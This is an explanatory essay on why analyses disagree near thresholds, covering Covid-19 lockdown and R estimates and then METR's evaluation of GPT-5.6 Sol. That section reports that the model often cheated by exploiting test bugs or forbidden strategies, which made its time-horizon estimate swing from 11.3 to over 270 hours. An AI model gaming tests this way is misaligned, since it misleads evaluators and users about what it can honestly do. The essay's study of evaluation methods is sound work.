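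Using data up to 29 March 2020, Castro and colleagues estimated a 26% probability that Spain's lockdown would stop the epidemic and a 74% probability that it would only slow it. Cases peaked around 18 April. The forecast may still have been sound, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, which the model could not have accounted for. Even three weeks after the peak, the predicted dates for confirmed cases falling below 1,000 spanned about three months.

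Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with artificial, error-free data and still obtained a wide range of possible futures, so better data would help less than one might hope. This is good evidence that nobody could have forecast the size and timing of the peak precisely, but weaker evidence that nobody could have predicted whether the lockdown would succeed. In the artificial epidemic the lockdown failed, and the fit gave this outcome a probability of 97%. However, their parameters imply a final *R* of about 2, far above the threshold, and the real epidemic in Spain was probably much closer to it.

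### How often will two analyses disagree?

We can calculate how often nearness to a threshold will produce opposite verdicts. Suppose that two teams each collect their own data, and that their estimates scatter around the true value in a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let *d* be the distance from the true value to the threshold, divided by the standard deviation of the estimates. Each estimate falls on the correct side with probability Φ(*d*), where Φ is the normal distribution function, and on the wrong side with probability 1 − Φ(*d*). The teams disagree if one is right and the other wrong. This can happen in two ways, so the probability is

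2Φ(*d*)(1 − Φ(*d*))

| *d* | Chance that a given team is wrong | Chance of opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% |

With about 500 cases a week, as in the health office example, the estimate of *R* has a standard deviation of about 0.06 from chance alone. If the true *R* were 1.06 in two similar towns, their health offices would reach opposite conclusions about a quarter of the time, even if neither made a mistake. Even when two teams agree, both can be wrong, and at a *d* of 0.5 this happens in about one in six of the cases in which they agree.

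The calculation changes if the teams analyse the same records, because their estimates then scatter around a value that chance has already moved away from the truth. The chance of disagreement depends on the distance from this shifted value to the threshold, measured in units of the spread caused by the analysts' choices alone. Sharing records usually makes disagreement rarer, but it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. Suppose the true value is exactly on the threshold and a fraction ρ of the variance in the estimates comes from the shared sample. Averaged over possible samples, the chance of opposite verdicts is arccos(ρ)/π. If ρ is 0.8, this is about 20%, compared with 50% for independent estimates, but each verdict is still equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold.

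Analysts' choices can still produce substantially different estimates. Brockhaus, Wolffram and colleagues (2023), in *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?*, compared eight ways of estimating *R* from German Covid-19 data. *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* reports that most of the difference came from two choices: the assumed time between one infection and the next, and the number of days over which to smooth the data. When growth is steady, assuming a different time between infections changes *R* but usually leaves it on the same side of 1. A different smoothing period can change the date on which *R* appears to cross 1, so near that date it can move the estimate to the other side of 1.

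A bias that both teams share is worse, because more data does not reduce it and the teams' agreement hides it. Suppose the true *R* is two standard deviations below 1, but expanded testing makes cases appear to rise and pushes both estimates up by four standard deviations, so that they centre on a point two standard deviations above 1. The teams disagree only 4% of the time, as they would without the bias, but about 95% of the time they both wrongly conclude that the epidemic is growing.

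## Did real disputes over Covid-19 policy arise this way?

Disputes over Covid-19 policy arose only partly in this way. The dispute over whether lockdown stopped Europe's first wave was mainly about what had brought *R* below 1, since everyone agreed that it had fallen that far. A related dispute about England did depend on a threshold, because it concerned whether *R* was already below 1 when lockdown began. Gandolfi and colleagues' two-group threshold could explain why studies of schools conflicted, but they did not test that explanation.

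### What brought *R* down in 11 countries

In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), Flaxman, Mishra, Gandy and colleagues at Imperial College London analysed daily deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020. They estimated how five measures affected *R*: advice to keep a distance from others, self-isolation, school closures, bans on public events, and lockdown. Their two main findings were that the measures had averted about 3.1 million deaths and that lockdown had cut transmission by 81% (75% to 87%). *The coronavirus response* describes how these findings were received. The Belgian state cited the study in a legal case to defend its policy.

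The model infers past infections from deaths, using the typical delay between the two. In each country *R* starts at its own initial value, *R*0, and then changes only when a measure begins:

*R* = *R*0 × exp(−(sum of the effects of all measures in force))

A measure with an effect of 1.66, for example, cuts *R* by 81%. The model holds *R* constant between measures, so if people began to stay at home a week before lockdown, it could represent the resulting fall in *R* only as a drop on the date of some official measure.

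Imperial had also built a model for the United States in which *R* depends on mobility, measured by Google's data on visits to shops, workplaces and transit stations. A further term, which varies from week to week, absorbs changes that mobility does not explain. *R* can therefore fall gradually and before any official measure. Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, fitted both models to the European deaths. The two fits looked much alike, but the values of *R* behind them did not:

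| Country | *R* the day before lockdown, step model | *R* at lockdown, mobility model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2.42 | 0.50 (0.27 to 0.79) |
| Denmark | 3.25 | 0.58 (0.28 to 1.05) |
| Austria | 2.96 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.55) |
| Switzerland | 2.67 | 0.93 (0.62 to 1.31) |
| Germany | 3.68 | 1.02 (0.68 to 1.47) |
| UK | 3.39 | 1.11 (0.75 to 1.60) |
| Italy | 2.90 | 1.30 (0.86 to 1.76) |
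| France | 4.06 | 1.69 (1.16 to 2.39) |
| Spain | 4.29 | 1.78 (1.22 to 2.42) |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 4.83 (3.47 to 6.45) |

Chin and colleagues concluded that the claimed benefits of lockdown "appear grossly exaggerated". Their results show that the size of the estimated benefit depends heavily on the model, but are much less clear about whether *R* was below 1 before lockdown. In the mobility model, *R* was clearly below 1 only in Norway and clearly above 1 in Belgium, France and Spain. In the other six countries the interval includes 1. The UK estimate also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, *R* fell from 4.46 to 1.46 (0.89 to 2.20) by the time of lockdown, which would mean that most of the fall came before lockdown but the epidemic was probably still growing.

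The mobility model fitted somewhat better overall. On one standard score, which rewards accurate prediction and penalises flexibility, it got 5,627 and the step model got 5,657 (lower is better). Its typical error in daily deaths was smaller in eight of the 11 countries, though not in the UK, Germany or Norway.

A better fit to deaths doesn't show what caused *R* to fall. Lockdown works largely by keeping people at home, so a model based on mobility attributes much of lockdown's effect to mobility. Chin and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking at *R* when lockdown began, but that value doesn't show what would have happened next without a lockdown. People who chose to stay at home for one frightening week might not have continued for two months.

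### Imperial's third model

Imperial's researchers first responded as reviewers of an earlier version of the critique. They proposed a third model that combined mobility with lockdown as the only official measure, and lockdown still had a significant effect. Chin and colleagues objected to leaving out the other measures and added them. With data up to 5 May, the 95% interval for lockdown's coefficient in the expanded model ran from −0.23 to 4.25. Because the interval included zero, lockdown's effect was not statistically significant, but the effects of mobility and banning public events were. With data up to 12 July, the interval ran from 0.23 to 1.43, and lockdown's effect was significant.

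The verdict changed because the estimate crossed a decision threshold, even though the second interval lies entirely within the first. The earlier data were compatible with both no effect and a very large one, so they had never shown that lockdown did nothing. Flaxman complained, in connection with other studies, that news coverage often turned a lack of evidence for an effect into a finding of no effect (*What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?*, a 2021 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog).

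Chin and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from the third model, because official measures change mobility and the two are hard to separate. That is a good reason to distrust both results, including the one that favours lockdown.

They also accuse Imperial of selective reporting, arguing that the team already had the mobility model and its data but published only the model most favourable to lockdown. They add that Imperial left out Greece, the Netherlands and Portugal, where the results were among the least favourable. Including these countries reduced the average effect of lockdown in the step model from 80% to 73%, and extending the data to July reduced it to 64%. These effects are still large, so the choice of countries mattered much less than the choice of model.

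### The Swedish exception

Sweden never imposed a lockdown, but *R* fell below 1 there too. The published step model could fit this because it gave the last measure in each country an extra country-specific effect. That measure was lockdown in most countries but a ban on public events in Sweden. In *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) ran Imperial's code and found that the ban had apparently cut *R* by 71% in Sweden and by less than 2% in the other ten countries.

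They suspected that the model attributed most of the fall in *R* to whichever measure came last. To check, they changed some debatable definitions. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March 2020 and of more than 50 on 29 March. If the first date counts as the ban, school closure becomes the last measure, and the model attributes most of the fall to it. Sweden closed only its upper secondary schools and universities, so it could also be counted as never having closed its schools. The model then attributes most of the fall to advice on social distancing. The fitted curve for *R* looks similar each time.

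This is a problem of identifiability. Governments introduced the measures within days of one another, and the delay between infection and death is long and varies from person to person. Deaths alone therefore provide little information about the effect of each measure. Soltesz told Lund University that individual measures may well have worked, but that the model could not determine how effective they were.

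Flaxman and colleagues published a reply alongside Soltesz and colleagues' critique. They accepted that deaths in a single country could not separate the effects of the measures, and that they should have been more explicit about the large Swedish effect. But they had wanted to find what worked in most countries, and argued that comparing countries made this possible. Their revised model gave every measure a shared effect and a separate effect in each country. Its results stayed much the same when they left out one country at a time. They also calculated the probability that lockdown was the most effective of the five measures. It was 76% in the simplest model, which assumes the same effects everywhere; 96% when they combined separate fits for each country; and 100% in both the published and revised models.

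They also simulated epidemics in which one measure cut *R* by an average of 59% and the others by about 5%. An unrecorded influence, such as a spontaneous change in behaviour, also reduced *R* at a random date. The published model correctly identified the strong measure. This answers the criticism that the model always favours the last measure, but not the concern about voluntary behaviour. In most of the real countries, mobility began to fall shortly before lockdown rather than at a random date, so a model given only the dates of official measures could easily attribute the effect of voluntary changes to lockdown. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation cannot rule out other explanations of the real data.

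A threshold at *R* = 1 explains little of this dispute. If *R* had fallen from 8 to 4 instead of from about 3.5 to 0.7, the two sides could have had the same argument about how much of the fall lockdown caused.

### Was *R* below 1 before England's lockdown?

Another Imperial team, Knock, Whittles, Lees and colleagues (2020), studied England with a far more detailed model. It divided the population by age, followed patients through hospital, and used data on deaths, admissions and tests from seven regions. They concluded that only full lockdowns had brought *R* below 1, and that *R* was well above 1 in every region just before the first lockdown.

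Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the model to test how much this conclusion depended on the model's assumptions. One assumption concerned how contact between people could change over time. Knock and colleagues represented contact by straight lines that could bend only at 12 chosen dates, mostly dates of government decisions. These included the advice to work from home on 16 March 2020 and the announcement of lockdown on 23 March, but not the public information campaign of 4 March, the start of self-isolation on 13 March or the closure of schools on 20 March. When Wood and Wit replaced the lines with a flexible smooth curve, that change alone reduced the estimate of *R* on the eve of lockdown from well above 1 to about 1.

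They then corrected two delays. Knock and colleagues had assumed an average of 4.6 days from infection to symptoms, but the study they cited gives 5.5, and Wood and Wit used 5.8 from a review of several studies. Knock and colleagues had also assumed an average of four days from symptoms to hospital, but four days is the median in their source. The average is about 6.5 days, because some patients take much longer than others. With both corrections, *R* fell below 1 some days before lockdown. Wood and Wit had also shortened the time between one infection and the next, which made little difference and if anything moved the date *R* fell below 1 slightly later.

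The delays determine when the infections behind each hospital admission or death are estimated to have occurred. Together the corrections add 3.7 days, which moves the infections that much earlier relative to lockdown. If *R* was falling by 10% a day in mid-March, this shift would lower the estimate for the eve of lockdown by about a third, for example from 1.2 to 0.8. Here a modest change in the assumptions does reverse the conclusion, much as Gandolfi and colleagues describe, although the threshold is the ordinary one at *R* = 1.

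The two sets of changes also differ in kind, because using a median as an average is a mistake, while letting contact change only on certain dates is a modelling choice. The alternative, a smooth curve, can blur a sudden drop and so make *R* appear to fall too early. Wood and Wit tested for this by reducing the smoothing to a quarter, and the result held.

Knock and colleagues published a revised version in 2021. According to Wood and Wit, it did not mention their critique and kept both the 12 dates and the disputed delays. But it assumed a shorter time between infections, and its results moved partway toward the critics' position. It put *R* below 1 in London before the first lockdown and slightly lower in the other regions than the earlier version had.

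Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) repeated the argument before the Royal Statistical Society in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, and a more direct exchange followed. In the published discussion, some researchers asked whether assuming smoothness might hide abrupt changes. Others objected that daily deaths alone could not support such a strong conclusion, and that anyone who believed infections had peaked early should explain why and check other kinds of data.

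One other kind of data does support Wood and Wit. The REACT-2 study tested a random sample of people in England for antibodies and asked those who had been infected when their symptoms began. The resulting curve of infections does not depend on the delay between infection and death. It peaks about nine days before lockdown, and *R* calculated from it falls below 1 about four days before. New infections can decline while *R* is still above 1 if *R* is falling fast enough. People may misremember dates or mistake an earlier cold for Covid-19, and Wood and colleagues think such errors inflated the earliest part of the curve. But they calculate that the errors are too few to explain the whole decline before lockdown. On balance, *R* in England as a whole was probably at or below 1 by the time lockdown began.

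It doesn't follow that lockdown was useless, as Wood and Wit themselves stress. If *R* stays at 0.9, each current infection leads to nine more before the chain dies out. If lockdown reduces *R* to 0.6, each leads to only 1.5. Whether lockdown was needed to turn the epidemic around depends on whether *R* was already below 1, but the number of infections it prevented does not jump at that threshold. In much of the public argument, people treated these as the same question.

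### What later evidence added

Wood and colleagues also reconstructed infections in nine other places from daily deaths. *R* was typically around 1 when lockdown began. It was clearly below 1 before lockdown in England, Italy and the Netherlands, and still well above 1 only in Belgium. Chin and colleagues, who also criticised the original study, partly disagree about which countries had crossed the threshold. Their mobility model put *R* at 1.30 in Italy and clearly above 1 in Spain.

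Estimates based on cases suggest the opposite. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* found *R* significantly above 1 before lockdown in 15 of 19 European countries, and significantly below 1 in Denmark and Germany. The method smooths the data, so it cannot rule out that *R* fell below 1 before lockdown in countries such as Austria and Switzerland, where it appeared to do so very soon afterwards. Testing also changed rapidly that spring. Samir Bhatt of the Imperial team pointed out on Gelman's blog that from early March the UK tested only suspected cases in hospital, so its case counts lagged behind infections. For most countries, it remains unclear whether *R* fell below 1 before lockdown.

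Later waves did not settle the dispute either. Flaxman argued in January 2021, citing Ireland, that so many countries had locked down a second or third time that the effects were visible to the naked eye. Wood and colleagues answer that the pattern would appear even if lockdowns did nothing, because governments impose them as a last resort while cases are rising, and every wave eventually ends. Cases also lag behind infections, so they may still be rising after infections have peaked. In their reconstructions, the start of a lockdown coincided with the start of a fall in infections only for Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second. But waves were broader in Sweden and Switzerland when those countries did not lock down, which suggests that lockdowns made infections fall faster.

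Predictions offer a stricter test. Early in 2020, an Imperial study predicted about 35,000 deaths in Sweden's first wave if the whole population kept its distance without a full lockdown. Fewer than 6,000 people died. This is only one model's prediction for one country, but it suggests that the modellers underestimated the effect of milder measures and voluntary caution. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* supports this with data from the United States. Methods that did not compare places with and without a measure tended to overestimate its effect, because people were changing their behaviour at the same time.

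Gelman argues that the effect of lockdown depends on the alternative it is compared with. The effect was surely large compared with people carrying on as normal, but it may have been much smaller compared with what frightened people were already doing by late March. Some of the disagreement between the published estimates comes from leaving that comparison unstated.

### Does a threshold explain the conflicting school studies?

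Gandolfi and colleagues cite four studies that found that schools, or closing them, had little impact, and three that found closing them very effective. They suggest that transmission in schools was subcritical in the first group and supercritical in the second. But they infer the phase from each study's conclusion. For example, they write that transmission outside schools must dominate in a model of Toronto because reopening schools made little difference there, although the study does not state the relevant parameters. Any finding would fit an explanation applied this way. Testing it would require estimating transmission inside and outside schools first, then checking whether those estimates predict what each study found.

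The studies also differ more obviously, in their settings and in what they measured. Those on the "little impact" side include studies of Italy's second wave and of outbreaks in English schools. Those on the other side include a comparison of government measures and a model of reopening in France. Some counted infections that spread within schools, while others estimated how closing schools affected the epidemic outside them. A school can have few outbreaks while its closure still slows the epidemic, for instance because parents stay at home.

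Gandolfi and colleagues do cite two publications, both about Australia, that disagree about "the same situation". One followed infected people and their contacts in schools and nurseries, and the other was an article arguing that the risks to children had been overlooked. Comparing their conclusions would not show whether two fitted models were on opposite sides of a threshold.

Their better evidence comes from studies that varied transmission in schools within a single model. In a model of Bogotá, reopening schools had almost no effect at up to 50% of capacity but a substantial one above 75%. This fits the two-group threshold, but it also fits the ordinary one, since extra transmission matters far more once it pushes *R* above 1. A Dutch study found that school measures could help considerably if other options had run out and *R* was still close to 1, which also fits either threshold.

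Real reopenings do not clearly support the two-group explanation either. *Shut and re-open* (Stage, Shingleton and colleagues, 2021) compares Denmark, Norway, Sweden and several German states. After six German states closed their schools, daily growth in cases was 49% to 82% lower than earlier trends implied, usually within about a week. Other measures began at nearly the same time, so Stage and colleagues do not attribute the whole fall to school closures. After later large-scale reopening, cases grew significantly faster in Germany, where they describe community transmission as relatively high, but not in Denmark or Norway, where it was low.

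This need not contradict Gandolfi and colleagues' formula, in which more transmission outside schools makes schools matter less. Stage and colleagues measured the number of cases, whereas the formula concerns how many people each case infects. They chose absolute numbers because these determine whether health workers can trace contacts. When schools began to reopen, Germany had recorded about 158,000 cases and Denmark about 7,000, a 22-fold difference but only about 1.6-fold relative to population. Larger numbers also make a small rise in growth easier to detect. Part of the contrast between Germany and its neighbours may therefore reflect which country had enough cases for the rise to be statistically significant.

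## How did one set of test runs give three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability?

The school studies used different data, so their disagreement could have had causes other than a threshold. But in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026, the same runs gave estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

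All three figures are 50% time horizons. METR uses this term for the length of task at which a model would succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR starts by finding out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete the task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four.) For some tasks it has no reliable human times and relies on an expert's estimate instead. The curve that METR then fits to the model's successes and failures is logistic, meaning that it falls in an S shape from near 100% on short tasks to near zero on long ones. The formula in METR (2026), a note from March on the method's assumptions, is equivalent to

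*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours. Fitting the curve gives the values of *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, with *h* at 8 hours and β at 1, the model would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The curve depends on the logarithm of task length, so going from 1 hour to 2 is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

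METR estimates the margin of error by repeatedly resampling its data. Each time, it randomly picks groups of similar tasks, then tasks within those groups, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting estimates.

METR (2026), a note on the method's limitations by one of its main authors, explains that a horizon of 11 hours is the amount of human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. People often misread it as the time that a model can work alone, but models usually finish much faster than people.

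A model's chance of success also varies widely between tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. A model's attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% predicted by a version of METR's curve that treats attempts as independent. Repeating a task therefore adds less information than independent attempts would, and an estimate for a strong model depends heavily on how many different long tasks the model attempts.

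### Three scores for the same runs

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. Using its standard scaffold, it detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested. Its usual practice is to mark such runs as failures. This time it also tried the alternatives:

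| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

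The choice of rule also changes how Sol ranks against its rivals. In May, METR had added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at an estimated 16 hours or more. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* described Sol's 11.3-hour result as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and less impressive than Mythos. At 71 or 270 hours, Sol would appear well ahead of both.

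This reversal is uncertain. The interval around Sol's 11.3 hours includes 16, so even the usual rule does not show that Sol was weaker. Mythos Preview's "at least 16" has no stated upper limit, so 71 hours does not prove that Sol was stronger. A fair comparison also needs the same rule for both models. METR's standard is to count cheating as failure, so comparing Sol's 270 hours with Mythos Preview's published figure gives Sol credit for cheating that would have counted against Mythos Preview.

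### A worked example

A small invented case shows how the three estimates come apart. Suppose that a model makes ten attempts at each of five task lengths:

| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Success rate, cheating as failure | Success rate, cheating discarded | Success rate, cheating as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 hours | 8 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
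| 8 hours | 6 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 3 | 5 | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| 32 hours | 1 | 7 | 10% | 33% | 80% |

We can find the horizon by drawing straight lines between these points, with task length on a logarithmic scale. If cheating counts as failure, success falls from 60% at 8 hours to 30% at 16. It reaches 50% a third of the way along, at 8 × 2^(1/3), or about 10 hours. If we discard the cheating runs, success reaches 50% between 16 and 32 hours, at about 21 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls below 80%, so the horizon is beyond the longest task, and we can't tell how far from these data.

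METR's logistic curve would still produce a number, because it always passes 50% somewhere. Fitting it to the example gives horizons of about 10, 19 and 320 hours. The last is ten times the length of the longest task and comes entirely from the curve's shape, extended far past the data. METR's figure of more than 270 hours for Sol arose in a similar way, since none of METR's tasks took longer than 30 hours.

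Nobody observed whether the model would have solved the tasks honestly in the example's 14 cheating runs. Counting those runs as failures assumes that none would have succeeded without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes that all would have. Discarding them assumes that the model would have succeeded as often as it did in its honest runs on tasks of the same length. For instance, it would have succeeded in three of the five cheating runs at 16 hours and a third of the seven at 32 hours.

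Suppose a rival model has a horizon of 16 hours. Our model would match it if two of the five cheating runs at that length would have succeeded without cheating. The evaluators can't find out whether they would have by reanalyzing the records. They would need new runs with the loopholes closed.

### Which rule is right?

METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring what a customer would get, because a model that breaks the rules of a task hasn't done the task. The rule also keeps the results comparable with those of earlier models. But it counts unwillingness to work honestly as inability. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so rewording an instruction might raise a model's horizon without making it more capable.

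The main argument for counting cheating as success is that somebody assessing danger may care more about the most a model could do, because underestimating it would be the worse mistake. Finding a flaw in a test also takes skill, and it is not always clear what counts as cheating, as Anthropic's flight-booking example showed. But the time horizon is based on how long a person would need for the intended solution. If that takes 20 hours and finding the loophole takes one, a model that finds the loophole has only shown that it can do an hour's work, but it would be credited with 20 hours. That makes 270 hours the hardest of the three figures to defend as a measure of software ability.

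Discarding the cheating runs would be reasonable if the model cheated whenever it noticed a loophole, regardless of how the work was going. But a model may be more likely to cheat when it is stuck. The remaining runs would then be disproportionately those that went well, and the estimated horizon would be too high. Even if cheating doesn't depend on how the work is going, this method needs enough honest runs on long tasks, and METR did not have them.

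The 11.3-hour estimate is the most useful of the three if we read it as a rough minimum for what Sol could do without cheating. The true figure could be lower, because the margin of error extends down to five hours and METR could only mark down the cheating it detected.

### Too few long tasks

The rule had such a large effect partly because METR had few long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 announcement of the version it used for Sol, describes 228 tasks. Only 31 of them take a human eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those, while the other 26 had estimated times.

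The best models were already solving many of the long tasks before Sol appeared. In March, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the data included 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To locate the 50% point, evaluators need tasks that the model often fails. When these are scarce, a few results on long tasks can change the estimate a lot.

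The choice of tasks made a large difference to METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, even though either set was reasonable and there was no question of cheating. METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours using all the tasks, but at seven hours and 11 minutes after leaving out the roughly 15% that are publicly available. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine.

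Near the end of the range, the curve can also give a model a lower score for better results. Language models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. The failures make the fitted curve flatter, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

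Counting cheating as success flattens the curve from the other end. In the worked example, β falls from about 1.8 under the first scoring rule to 0.5 under the last.

### Critics of the method

Critics disagree about whether METR's horizons are too long or too short. The March note considers errors in the human times, estimating that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimated times within a factor of four. With errors like these, the lengths of the tasks that appear longest are likely to be overestimated, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. One correction reduces those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

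*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, suggests instead that METR's horizons are too low. METR averages only the successful human attempts, but a person who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. Including failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, while the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all models similarly shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. The trend can therefore be fairly reliable even if we can't trust any single model's horizon, which is what METR needed for Sol.

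Nguyen and Fithian question whether a task's difficulty rises evenly with the time it takes humans. They used item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. For AI models, difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted results on unseen tasks better than a slightly improved version of METR's method.

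This matters less for Sol than for weak models, because its horizon is far above the flat region. But Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship isn't guaranteed to be steady on tasks longer than those now available. There could be another flat or steep stretch beyond 30 hours, and estimates of 71 or 270 hours depend on there not being one.

None of these objections comes close to explaining the gap between Sol's estimates. According to the March note, reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%, and leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Changing the scoring rule shifted Sol's estimate by a factor of about 24.

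### How METR reached a verdict anyway

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold. It based its view that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

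The two reasons are not equally strong. We can use a trend to predict how a typical new model will perform, but not to detect that a particular model has departed from the trend, which is the worry an estimate of 270 hours raises. The benchmark scores could reveal such a departure, but they came from OpenAI, whose model METR was evaluating and which had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. It also cautions that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

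METR had been in a similar position earlier that month, though without a dispute over cheating. METR (2026) describes a preliminary evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the results. METR again relied partly on the trend and on information from the developer, and judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. This time it also had some direct evidence of weakness, because Mythos 5 had chosen poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information on a separate open-ended task.

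METR set aside all three horizons for Sol and judged its safety in another way, so the different estimates did not lead to different verdicts on safety. The answer to a narrower question, whether Sol was ahead of Mythos Preview, does depend on which horizon is used.

### Harder tasks in November 2026

METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

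These results make the highest estimate for Sol look implausible. If the best public models reached 27 hours in November, Sol is unlikely to have reached 270 hours in June. Projecting back from 27 hours at the reported growth rate gives about 11 hours for a leading model in late June, or somewhat more if the 27-hour model was already a few months old in November. That is close to the estimate from METR's usual rule. This is only a rough check, because the two sets of tasks differ, Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in May, and the projection is for a typical leading model rather than Sol itself.

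Longer tasks make it easier to locate the 50% point, but many kinds of research have no answer that a program can check. METR therefore also tested judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, models in one task designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then graded. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above the bar. Models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The ratings show a good deal of progress over that year, which a count of useful designs would not show. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

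People also disagree about how far horizons on checkable tasks apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compares these horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside the companies. He estimates that the leading models of September have a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's data, which works out at about 12 minutes. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to mark them.

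The direction of this gap is credible, since OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. The size is much less certain, because the 26.7 hours is a figure Naam derived from a different index of AI capability, not a METR measurement. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible, in which case the models' failures on them would be weak evidence of the length of work they can handle.

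## Why was DeepSeek V4 Pro judged both two and eight months behind?

The estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the best models come from different tests, so they differ in both data and analysis. METR's three estimates for Sol, by contrast, came from a single set of runs.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A week later, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. On CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that DeepSeek had chosen to report, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

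The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's scores, but DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model about three to six months behind the best. In the fuller passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, this estimate rests on standard reasoning benchmarks, where V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those models' release dates imply a gap of about two to four and a half months, so DeepSeek's estimate was cautious. ChinaTalk, in its newsletter article *DeepSeek V4*, considered even three to six months too short.

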